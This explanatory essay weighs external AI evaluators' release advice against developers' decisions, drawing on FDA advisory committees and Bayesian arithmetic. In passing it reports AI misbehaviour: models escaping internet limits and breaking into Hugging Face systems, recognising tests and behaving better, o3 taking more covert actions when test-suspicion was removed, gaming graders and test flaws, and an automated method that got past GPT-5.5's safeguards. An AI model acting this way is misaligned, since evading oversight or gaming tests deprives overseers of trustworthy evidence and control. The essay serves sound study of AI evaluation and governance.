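# How much weight external evaluators' deployment recommendations should carry

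## Who gives outside advice on a release, and who decides

An external evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have given external evaluators access since at least early 2023, when outside teams tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its launch. Most of this work is voluntary, though a few laws and codes now call for it. Evaluators report to the developer, and often to the public. The developer then usually decides alone whether to release the model.

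The difficulty comes when the evaluator and the company disagree. Suppose an evaluator has two weeks with a model that a company plans to launch at the end of the month. The model deceives its users in some of the tests, and the evaluator advises against release. The company's safety staff have read the same transcripts and think one more round of training will fix the problem. The company can hold the model back, retrain it and test again, release it with extra safeguards, or launch on schedule. How much the evaluator's advice should count depends on how good the evaluator's judgment is and on what the company knows that the evaluator does not.

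Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale, consults panels of outside experts called advisory committees and sometimes acts against their advice. Researchers have counted how often this happens. The record in AI is much shorter, so the FDA is the main source of evidence here, and how well that evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the two situations are.

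### The evaluators and their access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It is best known for estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, without company involvement.

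Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. SecureBio works on biological risk, and its Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model handles practical problems in virology. Two evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tests of capabilities that may pose risks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and also tests advanced models for security risks.

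These organisations do different kinds of work for developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three. In an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods to the model. In a methodology review, it checks how the developer ran its tests and read the results, without repeating them. OpenAI chose a methodology review for its open-weight model gpt-oss because few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to rerun the experiments. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and score how much it helped them. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams early snapshots (versions of the model saved during development) and let some of them test versions with fewer safeguards. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

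All of that testing is done from the outside, usually through a programming interface, so it reveals little about how the company uses the model internally or whether anyone there would notice if it misbehaved. Tests shortly before a public launch would not have caught what happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

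Several evaluators and developers now favour embedded assessments as the remedy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines these as giving independent evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and non-public information comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work. The paper dates the first to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the second, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model involved.

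Use of the term "embedded assessment" has since grown faster than evaluators' access. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site with access to raw chains of thought and at least one internal-only model, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed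 free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By Charnock and colleagues' definition, Transluce's pilot falls short of an embedded assessment, although both parties call it one.

### Findings, risk judgments and recommendations

Most evaluators don't "approve" or "fail" a model, although people often say they do. Their work can yield three different products, and each requires an extra step beyond the evidence.

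A finding is what a test or review showed. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved at a significantly lower rate than its predecessors. The model also remarked much more often that it might be in a test, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the lower rate. That caveat is as much a finding as the rate itself, and neither is a recommendation about whether Google should release the model.

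A risk judgment combines many findings into a view of how dangerous a situation is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents its findings and its judgment separately. METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, set out six key facts, and then gave its assessment. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them highly robust. Someone could accept all six facts and still reject that conclusion, because it also depends on a judgment about how well each company's security would hold up.

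Risk judgments can be hard to act on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A manager who wanted to carry on and a colleague who wanted to slow down could both quote the review in support. The underlying evidence was also ambiguous. METR noted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential material it saw had several plausible interpretations.

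A deployment recommendation is advice to release a model, to withhold it, or to release it only on stated conditions. The release may be to the public or only to the company's own staff. To get from "the risk is low" to "release it", someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, what the benefits are worth, and whether an easier fix would be enough. Evaluators rarely take this step in public. They usually issue findings, and METR now issues risk judgments too. The well-known exception is Apollo Research, which in 2025 advised against releasing an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

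Evaluators are probably reticent about release decisions partly because their work is narrow in scope. A team that has studied scheming knows little about the same model's safeguards against biological misuse, and even less about the model's value to hospitals or programmers. Evaluators do make other recommendations, such as how a developer should improve its tests. Charnock and colleagues want them to publish any recommendations that a developer has left unaddressed, but a developer that declines to change a test has not rejected advice about a release.

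An evaluator that reports its results without advising on the release has neither opposed nor endorsed it. If the developer then ships the model despite an alarming finding, it may still have made a bad decision, but it has not overruled the evaluator.

### Who decides at the developer

Several groups within a company can take part in a release decision. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

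An outside evaluator is near the bottom of this chain, because its findings are evidence for people who themselves only advise. Developers seem comfortable with this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. OpenAI likewise describes outside input as additional evidence that helps inform its decisions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on what developers do.

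### How an FDA advisory committee works

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits its trial data to the FDA, whose staff spend months reviewing them. For some applications, typically novel or contested ones, the agency convenes one of its standing advisory committees, which each cover an area of medicine such as cancer or heart disease.

Most members of an FDA advisory committee are academic physicians, statisticians and other scientists from outside the agency, who serve fixed terms. The FDA often adds temporary voting members who know the disease under discussion. A consumer representative usually sits on the committee, and a patient representative often does. An industry representative joins the discussion but can't vote. The FDA screens the voting members for financial conflicts of interest before each meeting.

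The agency writes the questions, and their wording affects what kind of advice it gets. "Did the trial show that the drug lowers blood pressure?" calls for something close to a finding. "Do the benefits outweigh the risks for the proposed use?" calls for an overall judgment, and "Should the FDA approve this drug?" calls for a recommendation. One panel could reasonably vote yes on the first question and no on the other two. A committee that wasn't asked to weigh the benefits and risks has not given a recommendation, even if its vote was lopsided.

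Days before the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers each publish a briefing document. At the meeting, which is normally open to the public, each side presents its case, and the two sometimes interpret the same trial very differently. Members of the public may also speak, and patients often do. The committee then discusses the questions and, if the agency has asked for a vote, all members vote at the same time so that nobody can follow a senior colleague's lead. Each member then states their vote aloud and usually explains it.

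The vote does not bind the agency. FDA regulations give the commissioner sole discretion over what action to take, but in practice senior officials in the relevant FDA centre make most decisions, often weeks or months after the vote. They can approve the drug, decline to approve it in its present form and list the deficiencies, or approve it for a narrower group of patients than the company wanted.

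### Where the two cases differ

The FDA committee gives an opinion on a drug without testing it, based on evidence that the company produced and the agency's staff checked. AI evaluators more often produce their own evidence but don't recommend whether to release the model. The FDA's history is therefore most relevant to the less common cases in which they do.

A larger difference is who makes the final decision. The FDA judges another party's product under a statute, and the manufacturer may not sell the drug until the agency agrees. When officials depart from a committee's advice, they act as a third party between the company and the outside experts. An AI developer that departs from an evaluator's advice is judging its own product, which it has spent heavily to build and hopes to sell. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that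 uses non-public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The FDA influences its committees too, by choosing when to convene them and what to ask, but it has no product of its own to sell.

The developer knows its model far better than an evaluator who has had two weeks of access through an interface, and some of its reasons for rejecting advice will rest on tests the evaluator never saw. But an outsider can't easily tell those reasons from ones that merely suit the developer.

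Unlike a drug, a model may also change through further training between the outside test and the launch. A drug application specifies the molecule, the dose and the manufacturing process, and a company that wants to make a major change later has to go back to the agency. An evaluator who tests an early snapshot of a model may be describing behaviour that the developer has since removed, or only believes it has removed. Testing the final version shortly before its public release leaves a developer little time to act on bad news, yet outside teams often did this until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the most severe risks can also arise long before release, from use inside the company.

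Even an unchanged model can perform differently in a new setting. OpenAI points out that an agent's results depend on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. A developer that adds a tool after the test changes what the system can do without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds.

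The remaining gap is in standards of proof. US law requires a drug's maker to show "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. Companies normally agree in advance what a trial will measure and how they will analyse it. Experts on a committee still disagree about whether a trial met the standard, but they share a fairly clear idea of what meeting it requires.

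AI has few settled methods for evaluating risk. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that, without technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, assessors design their studies inconsistently and their results are hard to compare. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests. An evaluator's advice is therefore easier to dispute than a drug panel's vote, though the developer's own case for release relies on the same unsettled methods.

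## How far a recommendation should move a decision

An evaluator's advice can have weight in three senses, which people often confuse when arguing about evaluators. The advice can change what the decision-maker believes about the model. It can trigger a procedure, such as a written reply, more tests or a two-week pause. It can also determine the outcome, as it would if the evaluator had a veto.

A recommendation can easily have much more effect on procedure than on belief, or the reverse. When a smoke alarm goes off in an office, most people suspect burnt toast and leave the building anyway, because leaving takes little effort. The alarm hardly changes their beliefs, but it has full procedural weight. An FDA advisory committee is closer to the opposite, since officials may learn a great deal from its vote but aren't bound by it. How much procedural weight or power advice should have depends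 partly on how informative it is, so it makes sense to consider the effect on belief first.

### Updating on a warning

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evaluator's advice is if the model is unacceptably risky than if it is not. An evaluator who objects to every model or decides by tossing a coin has a ratio of 1, so their advice should not change anyone's mind, however eminent they are.

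Suppose, for illustration, that a developer sees a 5% chance that its new model is unacceptably risky before it hears from the evaluator, and that the evaluator issues warnings for 60% of unacceptable models and 6% of acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio of a warning is then 60/6, or 10, so a warning raises the odds that the model is unacceptable from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

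Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are unacceptable, and the evaluator warns about 30 of them. It also warns about 57 of the 950 acceptable ones. Of the 87 warnings, 30 are correct, again about 34%. Most of the warnings are therefore false alarms, even though the evaluator is ten times as likely to warn about an unacceptable model as about an acceptable one.

The lack of an objection is also evidence. The evaluator raises no objection to 20 unacceptable models and 893 acceptable ones, so the lack of an objection lowers the chance that a model is unacceptable to about 2%.

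Whether a 34% risk justifies holding the model back depends on the stakes. Let B be the cost of holding back an acceptable model, and L the loss that the developer avoids by holding back an unacceptable one. If p is the probability of unacceptable risk, holding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B and releasing has an expected cost of p × L. Holding is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > B / (B + L)

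If L is nine times B, the threshold is 10%, so the developer should release at its starting estimate of 5%. It should also release if the evaluator doesn't object, but hold if the evaluator gives a warning, even though the warning is probably mistaken.

Suppose instead that the evaluator has poor access and notices only flagrant problems, so that it warns about 20% of unacceptable models and 2% of acceptable ones. The ratio is still 10, and a warning still raises the risk to 34%. But the evaluator now misses four out of five unacceptable models, so its silence lowers the risk only from 5% to about 4%. Poor access can therefore make a clean report nearly worthless as reassurance without weakening a warning. A developer would be wrong to discount a warning because the evaluator "only had a week" and then cite the same evaluator's silence on its next model as reassurance.

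The inputs are too uncertain to calculate a release decision this way to the nearest per cent. The arithmetic is more useful for working out what someone must believe to defend a choice, so that colleagues can challenge those beliefs. With a ratio of 10 and a threshold of 10%, releasing after a warning makes sense only if the developer put the risk below about 1.1% beforehand. A developer that won't defend such a low estimate has to argue that the evaluator is less reliable than the ratio implies, or that the stakes are lower than the threshold implies.

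The rule also offers only two options, release or hold, while most real choices include others. A short delay for retesting gives up much less of the benefit than shelving a model, though it also avoids less of the loss. If two more weeks of tests gave up a fifth of B and avoided half of L, the threshold for choosing the delay over immediate release would be about 4%, and the developer in this example should prefer the delay even before hearing from the evaluator.

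### What the developer already knew

The 5% in the example should already include everything the developer has learned from its own tests, so the likelihood ratio should measure only what the evaluator's advice adds. If the company's staff had already seen the same behaviour in their own transcripts and allowed for it, a warning based on that behaviour adds much less information, and its ratio might fall from 10 to 2. The risk then rises from 5% to only 9.5%, just under the 10% threshold, so the decision changes from hold to release.

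A small difference in overlap can therefore matter a lot. With these stakes and this starting estimate, a warning justifies holding the model back only if its ratio is at least 2.1.

"We knew that already" is a legitimate but very convenient reason for giving advice less weight. It works only if the earlier knowledge raised the developer's estimate. If a company saw the alarming transcripts, dismissed them as a quirk and kept its estimate at 5%, it has not yet counted that evidence and should count it in full when the evaluator raises it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had already counted the evidence unless someone wrote the estimate down before the evaluator reported.

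The overlap to expect depends on the subject. Developers know their own training runs best, but Apollo Research argues that outsiders can pool expertise on scheming across several developers, since detecting it is not core to product development. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where the developer may lack the data or expertise. A company probably learns something new when a government team tests its model against classified knowledge of weapons, but not when an outside team reruns a public benchmark.

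Sometimes the public can see that a developer's results and an external evaluator's findings agreed, but not how much they overlapped. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. This made METR's report more credible to outsiders, but the report would have given OpenAI little reason to change its mind, at least on the points both had tested.

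A review of the developer's own methods has a different effect, because it affects the starting estimate. In its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce is examining how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. If those evaluations miss a great deal, OpenAI should revise the estimates it based on them, even if Transluce has found nothing new about any particular model.

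### Time and access

Nobody knows the equivalents of the 60% and the 6% for any AI evaluator. To measure them, researchers would need a large set of models whose risk they knew. The closest substitute is an experiment in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes one in which auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The auditors who found it had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and its training data. The team that could only query the model, as most outside evaluators do, did not find it.

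One experiment with a handful of teams can't establish a detection rate, but its result is in the direction one would expect. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with better access miss fewer dangerous capabilities and, with more context and time to rerun tests, also overestimate fewer. In the example, this would raise the 60% and lower the 6%.

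The paper separates access to the model, information about it and time. It combines the first two into three levels:

- **AL1:** The evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, including its chain of thought, and can test versions without safety training or filters. The developer supplies only basic information, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards. This "black-box" access might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
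- **AL2:** The evaluator can also train the model further on data of its own choosing and see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. The developer describes its internal tests in detail. This might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3:** The evaluator can inspect and change the model's internal states, and can read the developer's full internal reports. This "white-box" access probably gives the most accurate results.

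Charnock and his co-authors suggest AL3 for models with large jumps in capability when the release decision depends on the evaluation, which is when a recommendation is supposed to matter. Yet when their paper came out in January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They thought AL2 was clearly feasible for developers.

Deeper access also has drawbacks. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out details of its architecture, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help attackers. According to the paper, developers can address these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and adopting precautions from other audited industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. These precautions take staff time, which is often scarce just before a launch.

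Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code treats at least 20 business days of evaluation as appropriate for most serious risks and most methods. Most evaluations with published dates have been much shorter. The figures in the table come from miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes developers' and evaluators' own documents. An AI model did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked the results.

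| Model and launch | Evaluator | Disclosed testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | access 7 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
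| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | a one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list omits evaluations of undisclosed length, so it may not be typical. Some companies reported longer periods to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. Google DeepMind said the longest continuous access it gave outside evaluators to Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither company named its evaluators, so it is hard to judge what they did with the time.

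Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. These evaluators usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. They look a lot like the poor-access evaluator in the example, whose warnings deserve attention but who provides little reassurance by not raising any.

An evaluator may also abstain, which differs from both a warning and silence. Apollo Research received its first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. If an evaluator would run out of time just as often on a safe model as on a dangerous one, its abstention has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the developer should stay at 5%. If risky models are also harder to test, the ratio is a little higher. An abstention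 does not count as clearance in either case.

### Access is not evidence

Since those tests, outside teams have begun to spend much longer inside AI companies. Apollo Research's pilot places six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

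Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees with other critics that the OpenAI pilots fall short of employee-level access, but welcomes them as valuable investigations by credible partners. These views are compatible because how much access an evaluator had is a separate question from how much its conclusion should change anyone's mind, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

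In Bayesian terms, an evaluator's access matters only through its effect on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the recommendation is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. A team could spend a year on site, read everything it asked for, and still give advice with a ratio of 1 if it would have written the same report about a dangerous model. But an outsider with a good idea might find decisive evidence in one afternoon.

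Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* proposes three useful questions about any evaluation: what someone is claiming about the system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Much of the trouble with release advice arises because the claim differs from what was tested.

Apollo's pilot with OpenAI may become an example of how limited access affects the weight of an evaluator's findings. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. If Apollo finds nothing wrong in the part it can examine, that would be decent evidence about that part but weak evidence about the whole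 model, because an unacceptable model could easily have its problem elsewhere. If Apollo does find sabotage, the narrow scope hardly matters, since one serious problem may be enough to make a model unacceptable.

Test conditions create the same kind of gap. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested a model on a set of hacking tasks with different computing budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget the institute tried. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should present such a score as a lower bound. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens and advised that the model was too weak to worry about would have relied on a score that reflected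 the budget as much as the model's ability.

The same goes for safeguards. The institute's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's protections that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them. They had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the method repeatedly over long conversations. A team that typed requests by hand might have concluded that the safeguards held, and that conclusion would have been accurate for attackers who worked the same way.

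### Early and final snapshots

Evaluators often test a version that the public never uses. METR spent a week testing an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5, the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio assessed two pre-release snapshots of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's evaluators for GPT-5 also received the final launch candidates.

Even when an evaluator starts early, the developer may have little time to fix the problems it finds. METR received its first snapshot of GPT-5 four weeks before launch, the longest well-documented window in miclchen's list. It shared preliminary results on 1 August 2025, which left OpenAI six days to respond before the launch on 7 August.

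In the earlier example, the developer's staff think one more round of training will fix the problem. The evaluator's warning has raised the risk to 34%, and the threshold for holding is 10%. If retraining removes the problem in half of the models that have it, the remaining risk is 17% and the developer should still hold. If it works in three cases out of four, the risk falls to just under 9% and release becomes defensible. Retraining has to work at least 71% of the time, assuming that it creates no new problem. So a warning about an early snapshot still counts against the final model, and the developer can't dismiss it just because it was about an old version. How much it counts depends on how well the retraining works, which is the hard part to estimate.

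The best evidence that a repair worked is a second test. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside teams gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic tried to reproduce the findings and compared them with its own investigations of the snapshots and the final version. This quickly connects an early test to the released model, but the company is checking its own repair. If the evaluator's complaint was about deception, retraining may only have taught the model to behave well on that test, and an evaluator with new scenarios would be better placed to detect this.

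Even a second test on the final version would not reveal a gap in the company's monitoring, which Apollo Research counts as a risk outside the model.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may also work out that it is being tested and behave better, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A drug can't do this, but the doctors and patients in a drug trial can change their behaviour if they know who got the drug, so trials hide that from them.

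Researchers report that models now recognize evaluations more often. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. He also described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Such figures come from different tests and counting methods, so they are more reliable as evidence of a trend than as a ranking of the models.

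Most of them also count only what a model writes down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos Preview wrote that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs that the model recognized a test without saying so 6.5% of the time. An evaluator who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases.

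At least one model has behaved differently when it suspected a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as it worked. When the researchers removed passages in which the model suspected a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test might therefore have shown little more than half of o3's misbehaviour when it did not suspect a test. Apollo says evaluators couldn't have run this experiment with standard black-box access, because they had to edit the model's reasoning.

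GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately underperform, or sandbag, after telling it, in effect, that a high score could lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model did not sandbag, scoring 100% on two of the tests and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized a test of its alignment, against 0% in comparison samples without the incentive. OpenAI comments that readers can see both the reassuring result and the reason not to make too much of it. GPT-5.5 may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have done well because it recognized the test.

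Suppose that half of the unacceptable models that the evaluator in the example would have caught now recognise the test and behave well during it. The detection rate falls from 60% to 30%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 6%, a warning raises the estimated risk to about 21%. If the false-alarm rate also halves, a warning raises it to 34%, as before. In both cases a warning still justifies holding the model back. The absence of a warning, which used to bring the estimated risk down to 2%, now leaves it just under 4%.

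Test recognition therefore weakens a clean report more than it weakens a warning. If a model misbehaves even while it suspects it is being watched, that is fairly good evidence of a problem. But a model that recognises a contrived scenario may treat it as a game and do things it would never do to a real user. Reading the model's reasoning can help distinguish these cases, if the reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

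Apollo Research and AVERI want evaluators to assume that test recognition is always present and always affects black-box results. That seems a sensible working rule, but treating those results as worthless would be a mistake. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim describes both trusting evaluations and ignoring them as obvious ways to fail. With the numbers above, the weakened evaluator still provides enough evidence to change a release decision.

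### When evaluators disagree

Developers increasingly hear from several evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum thinks they should, and in an open letter it asks companies to let evaluators publicise how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. Nobody appears to have measured how often two AI evaluators testing the same model for the same risk agree.

External evaluators' estimates of the same model are likely to differ. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and when METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both estimates came from one organisation looking at one set of results. Two organisations with different budgets, harnesses and views on what counts as cheating could easily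 differ by more.

Suppose two evaluators are as reliable as the good one in the example and make their mistakes independently. One warns and the other has no objection. The warning multiplies the odds by 10 and the lack of objection multiplies them by about 0.43, so the risk rises from 5% to 18%, well above the threshold. If the evaluator who didn't object had poor access, the risk is 30%. On these numbers, evaluators are much more likely to miss a real problem than to report one that doesn't exist, so one clean report does not cancel out a warning.

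Agreement between evaluators needs the same care. Two independent warnings would raise the risk to 84%, but evaluators who test the same early snapshot through the same interface tend to miss the same problems and raise the same false alarms. If the second warning has a likelihood ratio of only 2 once the developer has heard the first, the risk is about 51%. That is still high enough to justify holding the model, but a developer who treated the warnings as independent would greatly overestimate the risk.

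Evaluators who seem to disagree are often assessing different risks. If SecureBio sees no problem with a model's biology skills and Apollo warns about scheming, the favourable biology report should do almost nothing to reduce the concern about scheming. A company that counts its evaluators' recommendations as votes will get this wrong, but it is less clear how it should combine them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their safety frameworks. They often don't specify how to combine those judgments, including whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

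### Who decides what risk is acceptable

People disagree about what "unacceptable" means, which the example has so far ignored, and this gives developers a serious reason to resist recommendations. An evaluator who advises against release has made a factual judgment about how dangerous the model is and a value judgment about how much danger is worth tolerating. Evaluators may be experts on the facts, but their training gives them no special authority on the value judgment, just as a structural engineer's skill doesn't settle how much a town should spend on its bridges.

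The objection is right about where the value judgment lies, but that doesn't mean the developer can disregard the advice. The developer needs to know how the evaluator's standards affect the likelihood ratio. A very cautious evaluator might warn about 80% of the models the developer would call unacceptable and 40% of those it would call acceptable. The ratio is then 2, and a warning raises the risk only from 5% to 9.5%, so a developer with a 10% threshold may reasonably release the model. The same caution makes the absence of a warning more informative, since it lowers the risk to below 2%.

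This works only if the developer knows how cautious the evaluator is. The evaluator can help by reporting its findings and risk estimate separately from its advice, and by stating how much risk it would accept. The developer can then apply a different standard to the same estimate, and later reviewers can see whether the two sides disagreed about the facts or about the standard.

The usual reply to the objection is that developers have no special authority over acceptable risk either. They do know some things that an evaluator doesn't, such as how much a delay would hurt them and which customers are waiting for the model, but those are mostly facts about B. Much of L, the loss from releasing a dangerous model, would fall on people who have no say in the decision. If the developer counts only a ninth of that loss, L equals B and the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. It would then release the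 model at a 34% risk, which would be rational given how it counts the loss. Evaluators can be too cautious, because a needless delay does them little harm, while a disaster that they failed to warn about could ruin them.

In other industries, neither party makes this choice. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it. AI developers each set their own thresholds. Crossing a threshold stops development or release in some frameworks and triggers stronger safeguards in others. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out safety margins, which allow for errors in estimating the risk or how well safeguards work.

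Until a public body sets such a standard, a developer could at least set its own threshold before the evaluator reports. The threshold would still be a value judgment made by people with a financial interest in deployment. But if the company had committed to 10% in March, it would find it hard to argue in April, after a warning and with the risk at 34%, that its threshold had always been 50%.

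## How often the US drug regulator follows its outside advisers

FDA advisory committees have held hundreds of recorded votes. Researchers usually measure how often the FDA follows them by the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that the agency's later action matched. In most counts, this rate is between 78% and 88%. It depends only slightly on when researchers check the FDA's action, but that timing largely determines whether the FDA appears stricter or more lenient than its advisers.

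### Two studies that seem to conflict

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 advisory committee meetings on drugs and medical devices that ended in a vote between 2008 and 2015. It treated the majority's answer to one voting question per meeting as the recommendation and checked whether the FDA had followed it within a year. The FDA had not done so in 22% of cases. It was stricter than the committee in 75% of these cases and more lenient in 25%. Zhang told BioWorld that she had often heard people put agreement at "more than 90%" (*FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but*, 2019).

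*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered a longer and later period but only drugs. The researchers collected the minutes of 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. At 314 of these, members voted on approving a new drug, approving a new use for an existing drug, taking a safety measure, or withdrawing an "accelerated" approval, which the FDA grants on preliminary evidence. The researchers excluded five ties, three FDA actions they could not classify, and eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced. By 30 November 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of the remaining 298 votes, or 88%.

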